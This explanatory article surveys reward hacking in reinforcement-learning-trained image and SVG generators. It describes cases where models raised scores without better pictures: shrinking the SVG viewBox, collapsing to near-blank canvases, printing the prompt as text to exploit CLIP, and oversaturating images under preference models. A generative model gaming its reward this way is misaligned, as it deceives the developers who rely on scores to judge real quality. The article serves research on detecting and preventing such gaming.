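# Reward hacking through visual rewards in image and vector-graphics generation

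## How generators are trained on scores computed from images

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model raises its training score while the quality the score was meant to measure stays the same or falls. In image generation, this score is usually a visual reward, meaning one computed from the finished picture. A program compares the picture with a target image or the prompt, or predicts how much people would like it, and training then makes high-scoring pictures more frequent. Every visual reward in use leaves out part of what people want from a picture, so training can raise the score without improving the picture.

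Training generators on scores computed from images is a new practice that has grown fast. Liu, He and Li (*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, 2026) count over 200 papers since mid-2025 on a single line of methods. Researchers have applied these methods to images, video, speech and 3D objects.

### Pixels and drawing code

Most image generators directly output a raster image, which is a fixed grid of coloured pixels. A flow-matching model, now the dominant type, trains on blends $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ of a picture $x_0$ and random noise $x_1$, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from each blend. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and steps against the predicted direction, typically tens of times, until it reaches a clean image.

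A language model can also draw by writing code, usually in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes an image as shapes, paths and colours. One line might define a red circle by its centre and radius. A separate program, the renderer, turns the text into pixels. Unlike a raster image, an SVG file stays sharp at any size, and a designer can edit it shape by shape.

*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on two SVG tasks. In image-to-SVG, the model receives a raster image and must write code that reproduces it, so a program can measure how closely the result matches the original. In text-to-SVG, the model receives only a description, which many different drawings would satisfy, so there is no target image to compare the result with.

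Developers first teach a model SVG by supervised training on existing files. Given an input $c$ and the reference code, split into tokens (short chunks of text) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid c) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid c, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_n \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}),$$

which is small when the model assigns a high probability to each correct token given the correct tokens before it. The rendered picture appears nowhere in this expression. A circle drawn with a circle element and the same circle drawn as a curved path look identical, yet the loss treats one as an error wherever the reference file uses the other. A wrong digit in a coordinate can cost no more than a wrong digit in a colour code, though the first may throw a shape off the canvas and the second may be invisible. There is a further mismatch, in that the model always continues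 from correct code during training and from its own code afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues found that supervised models misplace shapes, invent them, or fall into loops of repeated commands on complex inputs, and they blame the lack of visual feedback.

When a model writes code that is rendered as a picture, token sampling prevents the error in the picture from being backpropagated to the model's weights. At each position the model outputs a set of probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. A tiny change to a weight shifts the probabilities slightly, but the chosen token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so the picture has no useful derivative with respect to the weight. DiffVG, a differentiable renderer from 2020, uses no tokens. It describes a drawing as a small set of continuous numbers and passes gradients from the pixels back to those numbers. Pixel generators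 don't have the token-sampling problem either, so methods such as ReFL and DRaFT fine-tuned them by backpropagating through a differentiable reward network into the generator.

Reinforcement learning gets by without any gradient from the renderer or the scorer. It treats the generator as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs, and relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o)\big].$$

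The right-hand side uses the score $R(o)$ only as a number. The rest depends on the probability that the model gave to its own output $o$, which can be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues could therefore put an ordinary, non-differentiable renderer inside the training loop, in what they describe as the first online reinforcement learning for code of this kind. Their text-to-SVG model had no image encoder, and it received information about the rendered images only through the score.

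Pixel generators needed changes before the same approach would work. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the removal of noise as a series of decisions: the state is the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only at the end. Standard flow-matching sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so it offers little to explore, and computing the probability of a step takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues replace it with a random process that has the same distribution of images at every step. Each step is then drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to write down. They use 10 steps per image in training, because rough pictures are good enough to learn from, and the usual 40 afterwards. On GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions,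 the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both projects use the same algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in language models. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an output should be. GRPO drops that network and compares outputs with one another instead.

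A round of training begins with a prompt $c$, for which the current policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, called rollouts. The system renders or decodes each one and scores it, which gives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage, a number that states how much better or worse it did than its group. Rodriguez and colleagues use the mean-centred form,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

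while *DeepSeekMath* and *Flow-GRPO* use the standardised form,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If four drawings receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the mean-centred advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.14, gives roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts all score nearly the same.

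The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so. Let $r_i$ be the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. GRPO maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(r_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

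The clipping removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability far in a single update. The policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. For image-to-SVG, Rodriguez and colleagues drew 64 rollouts for each of 32 images, or 2,048 drawings per step, and ran 500 steps. Large groups are common with GRPO because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an output's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with those of the other outputs in its group.

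The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy matches a reference model, usually the model from which training started, and grows as the two diverge; $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers usually include it because a learned scorer is accurate only on outputs like those in its training data, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs similar to those. However, it does not correct the scorer, and it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Liu and colleagues saw the variety of their images collapse when they trained on a preference score without the penalty, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in their SVG runs and found that the reward rose further.

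GRPO responds only to differences in score within a group. If a scorer gives every rollout 0.3 too much, training is unaffected, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. If every rollout receives the same score, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that round.

### The families of visual reward

A pixel reward takes in two images, the target and the rendered attempt, and compares them point by point. Rodriguez and colleagues first rescale both to zero mean and unit variance and then compute

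$$R_{\mathrm{img}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\,\big\| I_{\mathrm{in}}^{\mathrm{norm}} - I_{\mathrm{pred}}^{\mathrm{norm}} \big\|_2^2,\ -1,\ 1\Big),$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and never below −1. What the picture depicts plays no part in it. Nor does the size of a pixel error track its importance to a viewer, and thin lines show this best: shift a black stroke by its own width and every pixel of it is wrong, although a person may hardly notice. On a set of icons made up largely of such line drawings, reinforcement learning moved the 7-billion-parameter model of Rodriguez and colleagues from 6.16 to 7.38 in mean squared error, which is worse, and from 85.2 to 90.0 in similarity of DINO features, which is better.

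DINO is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Comparing the features of two images gives a perceptual reward. LPIPS works similarly. For each image, DreamSim joins the features from three networks and passes them through a further layer. It then returns the cosine similarity of the two results, which is high when the images are similar in content and general look. Small displacements dominate a pixel reward but affect a perceptual reward much less. However, perceptual rewards measure exact geometry only loosely and miss anything that the underlying networks never learned to represent.

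Both of these rewards need a target image, so neither can be used for text-to-SVG or ordinary text-to-image generation, where the scorer can compare the output only with the prompt. The simplest text-image reward is the CLIP score. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared feature space. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the prompt's. It measures the overall match, but doesn't show which object is missing or how well each one is drawn. Rodriguez and colleagues also found it a weak training signal for vector graphics, because flat drawings made of simple shapes differ greatly from the natural images on which CLIP was trained.

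Narrower checks of the prompt use an object detector or a text reader. For counting, *Flow-GRPO* uses $1 - |N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}| / N_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a picture of three apples earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For lettering, it counts the single-character edits needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. Each reward measures one property precisely but measures nothing else, so a misshapen apple counts in full as long as the detector recognises it.

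Aesthetic and preference rewards estimate how much people will like an image. The Aesthetic Score is a rating that a small network computes from the image's CLIP features. It doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject isn't penalised. Preference models also use the prompt. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between images, and ImageReward is a similar model built on BLIP, another vision-language network. PickScore learned from pairs of images made for the same prompt, and its single score combines fidelity to the prompt with visual quality. The score doesn't preserve people's reasons for each choice. If people tended to pick the more colourful of two images, the model may have learned to reward colour, even in pictures far more colourful than any it was trained on.

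The last family is the vision-language judge, a general model that reads images and text and can be instructed to grade a picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get a number from one. Developers can have it write out a grade, add an output layer that predicts a score, or use the probability it assigns to an answer such as "yes". For text-to-SVG, Rodriguez and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter judge whether the drawing resembled the description, and in a stricter version also asked about clarity and appeal. They report that the judge agreed with human preferences better than CLIP did. A judge is the most flexible of the five scorers, since changing the instruction changes the reward. Its grade still leaves out anything not covered by the instruction or that the judge cannot make out in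 the image.

All five families score only the rendered picture, so two SVG files that render identically get the same reward, even if one has ten tidy shapes and the other has a thousand overlapping fragments.

### Hacked rewards and noisy rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns on the proxy, meaning the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average on the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies with

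$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, then cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), and the proxy is hackable. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among the robot's fixed cleaning plans. Proxies this safe are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, in any proportions, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

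By that standard practically every visual reward is hackable, so the property doesn't help much in identifying which ones cause trouble. The theorem shows that a harmful change to the policy exists, but only experiments can show whether training produces it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore says hacking has occurred when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In the pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe as typical, proxy and true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising. If training stops during that fall, the policy may still earn more true reward than it did at the start, and *Correlated Proxies* would not count the run as hacking. For images it seems more useful to count any period of training in which the score rises while the pictures get worse or fail to improve.

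The true objective is the quality of the picture, which no formula gives, so researchers use human raters or scores that they kept out of training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tracked four other automatic measures of image quality while they trained their policy on GenEval.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so outputs can receive the same score even when some are much better than others, and training gradually favours whichever of them is easiest to produce.

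A reward can also be inaccurate without being open to exploitation in this way. Suppose a scorer returns the true quality $q_i$ of rollout $i$ plus an error $b_i$. The mean-centred advantage is then

$$A_i = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (b_i - \bar{b}),$$

where the bars denote group averages. If the errors are random and unrelated to the pictures, the second bracket averages out over many rounds, and learning is slower but points the right way. If the error is larger for pictures with some particular feature, the second bracket favours that feature in every round, and the policy acquires it.

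Experiments on text support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model to write short Python programs and, with probability $p$, reversed all the test results for a group of rollouts. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, which is smaller but has the same sign for any $p$ below one half. The model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free 0.890 for rates up to 20% and lost two points at 30%, though with few runs per setting the losses could be somewhat larger. At 40%, performance fell sharply. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, which they say does not imitate a scorer that repeatedly makes the same mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the outcome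 depended heavily on the model. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, against 0.900 with the real tests.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Their model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. One flawed scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. After 150 training steps, the score from that scorer was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. The model trained on the flawed scorer had learned to list eight features when three were enough. Random errors in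 reading the model's answers only weakened the learning, and inaccurate scorers did no harm if they usually ranked the better answer above the worse one. The over-generous scorer did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied.

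## Why pixel and perceptual rewards can be gamed, with cases from vector graphics

A pixel or perceptual reward is a fixed calculation, so it overrates the same kinds of picture throughout training. Developers of SVG models have found three sources of falsely high scores. The scoring program may remove differences between the images when it renders and resizes them. The reward may be high for a worthless output, such as an empty canvas. The neural network behind a perceptual reward may respond strongly to features people would ignore, or barely respond to ones they care about.

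Several of the known cases come from a short appendix in which Rodriguez and colleagues describe how their own models exploited the reward. They give no counts or training curves for these cases, so the evidence shows that a policy can find such tricks but not how often it does.

### Shrinking the canvas

An SVG file can set the size of its rendered image through its `viewBox`, four numbers that give the corner, width and height of the visible region. Rodriguez and colleagues at first rendered each of the model's SVG files at the size given by its own `viewBox`, then resized the target image to match. During training the model began to write files with `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which made both images tiny, and the reward rose although the drawings had not improved.

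Shrinking images to a single pixel before comparing them can hide large errors. Suppose white counts as 1, black counts as 0, and black strokes cover 3% of a white target. If resizing averages the pixels, the target becomes one pixel of brightness 0.97. A blank drawing becomes one pixel of brightness 1, so its squared error is 0.0009, compared with 0.03 at full size. A drawing of a different object has zero error if it uses the same amount of black, so a house and a bicycle can be identical at this size. A perceptual reward doesn't help, because two images reduced to the same uniform colour also have the same features.

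Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the problem by taking the size and aspect ratio from the target image, so nothing the model writes can now change the resolution of the comparison. The flaw was in the code around the reward, and a better similarity measure would not have removed it.

### Drawing almost nothing

A policy can learn to draw too little even when its output is rendered at the correct resolution. In *Back2Struct* (2026), Yan, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn images of diagrams, charts and flowcharts into editable SVG code, and they rendered every attempt at the size of its target. Their first reward was a weighted sum of three parts: whether the file rendered, how close its length was to the reference code's, and how similar the picture was to the target. Under this reward, the policy collapsed to short files that rendered successfully but contained almost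 nothing.

They give two reasons. Any file that renders earns a fixed bonus, and a blank canvas already resembles a mostly white diagram. The second is easiest to see with mean squared error (MSE), using the same target as before.

A blank canvas is wrong only where the strokes should be, so its MSE is 0.03. Now take a perfect copy of the drawing and shift it until it no longer touches the target. It is wrong where the strokes should be and wrong again where it has put them, so its MSE is 0.06, twice that of drawing nothing. More generally, let the strokes cover a share $s$ of the canvas, and let a share $f$ of the copied strokes land on the target's strokes. Then

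$$\mathrm{MSE} = 2s(1-f),$$

which is smaller than the blank's error $s$ only if $f$ is greater than one half. The shifted copy must therefore overlap its target by more than half to beat an empty canvas. For a long straight line that has moved sideways, this means landing within half the line's own width. If the line is two pixels wide, an error of one pixel is enough to lose the advantage.

GRPO reinforces each rollout according to how far its reward is above or below the group mean. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains three drawings that overlap the target by 10%, 20% and 40%, and one blank canvas. The drawings have errors of 0.054, 0.048 and 0.036, and the blank has an error of 0.030, for a mean of 0.042. If the reward is one minus the error, the mean-centred advantages are −0.012, −0.006 and 0.006 for the drawings and 0.012 for the blank, so GRPO reinforces the blank most. A policy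 that cannot yet place its strokes accurately therefore gets a higher reward by leaving them out.

Rodriguez and colleagues normalise both images before comparing them, which changes the result less than one might expect. When two images each have zero mean and unit variance, the average squared difference between them is $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their pixel values. Their reward, before clipping, is therefore

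$$R_{\mathrm{img}} = 1 - (2 - 2\rho) = 2\rho - 1.$$

For the shifted drawing, the correlation is $\rho = (f-s)/(1-s)$. A copy that does not overlap the target at all has a correlation of about −0.03 and receives the minimum reward of −1.

The blank is a constant image, so its variance is zero and the normalisation divides by zero, a case the published formula does not define. Programmers often add a tiny number to the standard deviation, which turns a constant image into all zeros. Its average squared difference from the normalised target is then 1, and its reward is 0, the middle of the scale. A shifted drawing beats that only if its correlation with the target exceeds one half, which here requires an overlap of 51.5%, almost the same threshold as before. If the program instead gives constant images the minimum reward of −1, the blank loses its advantage.

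Normalisation changes the reward for nearly blank canvases. Under plain MSE, a single dot scores about the same as a blank canvas. Under the normalised reward, a dot that covers 1% of the target's strokes has a correlation of about 0.10 and earns −0.80, while a dot in the wrong place earns −1. Only a perfectly uniform canvas could benefit from the zero-variance case, so a policy is less likely to drift towards it gradually. However, the same convention would have given the `viewBox` trick the maximum reward, because two single grey pixels both become zero and match exactly.

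Yan and colleagues compared DINO features instead of pixels, but a blank canvas was still considerably similar to the targets, and the fixed bonus for rendering made it more attractive. Suppose that rendering and similarity each carry a weight of one half, that a blank canvas always renders and has a similarity of 0.6, that a good drawing has a similarity of 0.9, and that a file that fails to render scores zero. The blank canvas then scores 0.80. The good drawing scores 0.95 when it renders, so it must render in more than 84% of attempts to score higher on average. Before reinforcement learning, the model's files rendered in 56% of cases on easy diagrams and 27% on hard ones. GRPO would cancel the bonus if every rollout in a group rendered, but with failure rates like these, the bonus mostly favors simple files over complex ones.

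Training with the summed reward raised the share of files that rendered from 56.0% to 74.4% on easy diagrams and from 45.5% to 59.3% on medium ones. Similarity in DINO features, which the reward included, rose slightly on both. But LPIPS distance, which the reward did not include, worsened from 0.663 to 0.690 on easy diagrams and from 0.716 to 0.759 on medium ones. More successful rendering should have improved LPIPS, since the evaluation penalised failed files heavily, so the drawings themselves had probably become less faithful. When Yan and colleagues switched to a reward that gives a blank canvas zero, training improved all these measures.

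The same bias can distort an evaluation. Earlier work had padded each picture to a white square and substituted a plain white image for any file that failed to render. Yan and colleagues found a case in which this white image scored better than an imperfect drawing that did render, on both LPIPS and SSIM, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. For a target with heavy padding, the white image reached an SSIM of 0.9088 out of 1. They now substitute a black image and stretch the pictures instead of padding them. This lowers the score of a broken file, though a valid file that draws nothing still renders as white.

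*GVR-Coder* (2026) warns that a reward for tidy appearance may also favour diagrams that are oversimplified but not blank, because very simple diagrams have fewer places where layout errors can occur.

### Rewarding short code

A purely visual reward does nothing to discourage clutter in the code, so developers have a good reason to reward short files. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *RefineSVG* that their model tended to add redundant elements during reinforcement learning, which lengthened the code without improving the picture. *Chart2SVG* (2026) adds a penalty for long or redundant code to discourage a model from repeatedly drawing overlapping shapes.

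Rodriguez and colleagues compare the length of the output, $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$, with that of the reference code, $L_{\mathrm{gt}}$, both in tokens:

$$R_{\mathrm{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{L_{\mathrm{gt}}}\max\left(0,\ L_{\mathrm{pred}} - \frac{L_{\mathrm{gt}}}{2}\right)\right)^2.$$

They clip the result to between −1 and 1. For a reference of 1,000 tokens, an output of the same length exceeds half the reference by 500 tokens, so it earns $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Outputs of 500 and 200 tokens both earn 1, because the maximum in the formula is zero. An output of 1,500 tokens earns 0, and one of 2,000 earns −1 after clipping.

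In some runs the model wrote shorter and shorter files until it collapsed and its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the length reward, which they say keeps rising as outputs shrink below half the reference length. But in the printed formula, the reward is constant from half the reference length down to zero. Either the code they ran differed from the formula or their explanation is slightly wrong.

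A flat reward could still have allowed the collapse. The formula gives a model a reward of 0.25 for cutting its output from 1,000 tokens to 500 and does not penalize further cuts. A policy whose outputs average 500 tokens also produces some of 300, and the length reward treats these as equally good. Only the visual reward can discourage the shorter outputs, and it may do so weakly when the longer drawings are misaligned. The blank-canvas problem, if present, also favors shorter outputs.

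Rodriguez and colleagues considered a fixed reward of −1 for any output below half the reference length, but found it more stable to give the length reward a weight of 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually. At that weight, halving a file from its reference length increases the total reward by 0.025. If the pixel reward has a weight of one, a drop of 0.0125 in the correlation with the target cancels this gain. With a length weight of one, the drop would have to be 0.125. The low starting weight therefore lets the model learn to draw accurately before shorter files earn much reward.

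In the final runs, code length came close to that of the references without collapsing. The supervised 7-billion-parameter model wrote on average about 2,800 tokens more than the reference before reinforcement learning and 248 more afterward. The 3-billion-parameter model went from about 2,500 tokens more than the reference to 199 fewer, while its pictures became more accurate. So a length reward can work as intended, although its formula still gives an empty file the maximum reward.

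### Writing the prompt into the picture

In text-to-SVG generation, where the CLIP score compares the image only with the prompt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models commonly raised their score by using SVG's text element to print the prompt on the canvas. Asked for a purple clipboard, for instance, a model can write the words "purple clipboard" instead of drawing one. This is unusually easy in SVG because a language model only has to copy the prompt into the file, whereas a pixel generator must learn to form legible letters.

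The trick works because CLIP's image encoder responds to written words as well as to objects. Adding words to a picture can change how CLIP classifies it, a weakness that researchers had described as "typographic attacks" by 2021, according to *Dyslexify* (2025). In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. About 55% of the images contained text, and in around 60% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Typical examples are book covers, posters and advertisements. A network trained to match such images with their captions can do much of the matching by recognizing the words in the image.

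They then erased text from the images and measured how the CLIP score changed. Images with text had an average score of 0.336. Painting over all the text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over similarly shaped areas in random places lowered it only to 0.326. Erasing only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered it to 0.299, nearly as much as erasing all the text. A drop of 0.039 is substantial because CLIP scores for matching pairs lie close together. LAION's builders had discarded every pair below 0.28, so removing all the text took the average more than two thirds of the way down to that cut-off.

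LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP model to select the image-caption pairs, so some of the text in the collection is there because CLIP already favoured it. This makes it harder to tell whether the captions caused CLIP's bias towards text. Lin and colleagues therefore trained new CLIP models on different parts of the collection. Models trained on pairs whose captions repeat the text in the image became good at spotting words but lost most of their ability to handle ordinary image-text tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that such captions can cause the bias. Lin and colleagues also tested images containing only words on a plain background, much like the hacked SVGs, and found that a CLIP model trained on LAION was more biased towards text than OpenAI's original.

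To counter reward hacking, Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements, and related elements that spell out the prompt, before rendering the file for scoring. They also added a vision-language judge to the reward, so that CLIP similarity alone no longer determined the score.

Removing the text elements stops the easiest version of the trick, but a model can still draw letters as curved paths, though that takes much more code and is harder to discover by chance. Some prompts also call for lettering, such as a stop sign or a shop logo, and a scorer that deletes the words cannot reward a model for getting them right. *Dyslexify* lists several studies in which text inside an image misled vision-language models, so a judge that marks a picture against a written rubric may also give credit for words.

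A more direct remedy would be to change the encoder. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) identifies the attention heads, small components of the network, that carry information about written words, and weakens their response when the model runs. Across five CLIP models and four sets of attacked images, this improved recognition by up to 46.9% and reduced performance on general image tasks by at most 1%. Those tests used fixed images, whereas a policy in training would keep generating new ones that could exploit any remaining response to text.

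Sometimes an encoder responds too little to an error that matters. *Chart2SVG* points out that a small error in a mark, a tick or a label can change the data that a chart conveys while the picture remains similar overall. A bar drawn at 45 instead of 40 is a factual error, yet it may barely change a perceptual reward. The error can then persist even if the policy does not exploit the reward, because correcting it would earn little.

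### Optimising images directly against a metric

Image researchers encountered these problems before anyone trained SVG models by reinforcement learning. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied metrics that rate an image by comparing it with a reference. They started with white noise or a heavily compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels step by step to improve the score against the original. If a metric is a sound objective, this should recover the original.

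All 17 metrics tested gave the final image a much better score than the starting one. Only some led back to the reference, and many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting one, often with distortions peculiar to the metric. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the information a metric discards. If a metric turns every image into a different internal description, only the reference gets a perfect score. But when other images share the reference's description, they also score perfectly, and the optimiser may stop at an ugly one. For example, a metric called GMSD measures how much the error varies across the image, so it doesn't penalise a severe distortion that is equally strong everywhere.

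They then took ten of these metrics, added simple pixel error (the mean absolute difference between pixels), and trained 44 neural networks, one for each of the 11 metrics on each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric also scored best on that metric, which confirmed that the optimisation had worked. But when 25 participants compared pairs of images made with different metrics, their rankings agreed poorly with those of most metrics.

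The visible faults in the images followed from what each metric measured. Networks trained on simple pixel error produced blur, because an average of all plausible sharp images is the safest guess when the details are uncertain. For black strokes on white, where grey is not an option, the safest guess is a blank canvas. Metrics that rely heavily on edges led to false ripples around the edges. Ding and colleagues call these weaknesses "shortcuts", because the network can reproduce the edge statistics without restoring the image. Another metric gave higher scores to exaggerated contrast.

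LPIPS and a related neural metric, DISTS, gave the best images in three of the four tasks, while simple pixel error and a version of SSIM did best at removing noise. A metric's agreement with human ratings of existing images poorly predicted these results. On TID2013, a standard collection of distorted images, LPIPS had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with human ratings, against 0.85 for FSIM, one of the metrics that produced ripples. Training on FSIM created distortions unlike the familiar ones it rated well.

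A perceptual metric can work well as a training objective and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested how often metrics pick the one of two images that people find more similar to a reference. DreamSim, which Rodriguez and colleagues used as a perceptual reward, was right 96.2% of the time. The researchers then altered the reference image to mislead the metric, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. DreamSim's accuracy fell to 0.5%, DINO's from 90.2% to 1.1%, and one CLIP model's from 87.2% to zero. Earlier work they cite found that LPIPS is vulnerable too, and a version of it trained to resist such attacks was still right only 16.2% of the time under attack.

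Another of their experiments is closer to reward maximisation. They altered a plain grey image to make its CLIP features match those of a chosen photograph. The result was meaningless noise with a high similarity score. When they repeated this with a CLIP model they had trained to resist small perturbations, the image came to resemble the photograph in content. Models trained this way also did well on the comparison test, where the best scored 95.0% normally and 87.2% under attack. They are therefore plausible candidates for a perceptual reward, but Croce and colleagues did not train a generator on one.

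An SVG policy would struggle to carry out such an attack. The attacker follows the metric's gradient and adjusts every pixel separately, whereas the policy receives only a score and draws with shapes. Covering a whole canvas in fine noise would take an enormous number of elements, which a length reward would also penalise. A pixel generator fine-tuned by backpropagating through the reward network is more exposed, because its training uses the gradient and it can change individual pixels. The SVG policy's limits may explain why the known hacks in vector graphics are as crude as a tiny canvas, an empty page or a line of text.

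When a target image exists and the resolution is fixed, training on even a single imperfect metric can improve an SVG model substantially. Rodriguez and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model separately on different rewards and measured LPIPS, where lower is better and which none of the rewards used. The pixel reward alone lowered LPIPS from 17.44 to 10.90, and DreamSim alone lowered it to 11.30. DINO feature similarity rose from 92.6 to about 95.9 in both runs. But these figures are the best each run reached at any checkpoint, so they would not reveal a decline later in training.

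## How aesthetic and preference rewards are gamed in image generation

A text-to-image policy has no target picture to match, so it can change the colours, the composition or the people shown in any way that raises the score. Gaming the reward often produces a polished picture with the wrong qualities, which is harder to spot than a blank canvas.

Researchers noticed reward gaming as soon as they began to fine-tune generators on learned scores. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced ReFL, added the generator's original training loss to the reward loss to avoid rapid overfitting. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, training on the Aesthetic Score first improved pictures of animals and then produced nearly the same picture every time. Training on HPS made images more colourful and less photographic. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu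 and colleagues reached the same GenEval accuracy with or without a KL penalty, but without it DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. All three papers were about training methods and treated the gaming as a side issue.

### Four rewards and eight scores

Hong and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token as a language model generates text, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards. The rewards were HPS, the preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together.

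Eight scores were tracked throughout training. HPS, the Aesthetic Score, PickScore and DeQA measure visual quality or human preference. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure how well the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

When Grounding DINO or ORM was the reward, the training reward rose steadily while HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA clearly fell. When HPS was the reward, HPS and the Aesthetic Score rose, but the Grounding DINO and ORM scores dropped. Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards.

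PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The PickScore result is the most informative because PickScore and HPS are both meant to predict human preference. If people would have preferred the new images, both scores should probably have risen.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually oversaturated images in which objects were less accurate and less well placed. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, making those objects easy to detect and match with the prompt. These images followed the prompt more closely but were less varied and less realistic.

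Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives the results for Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

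| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
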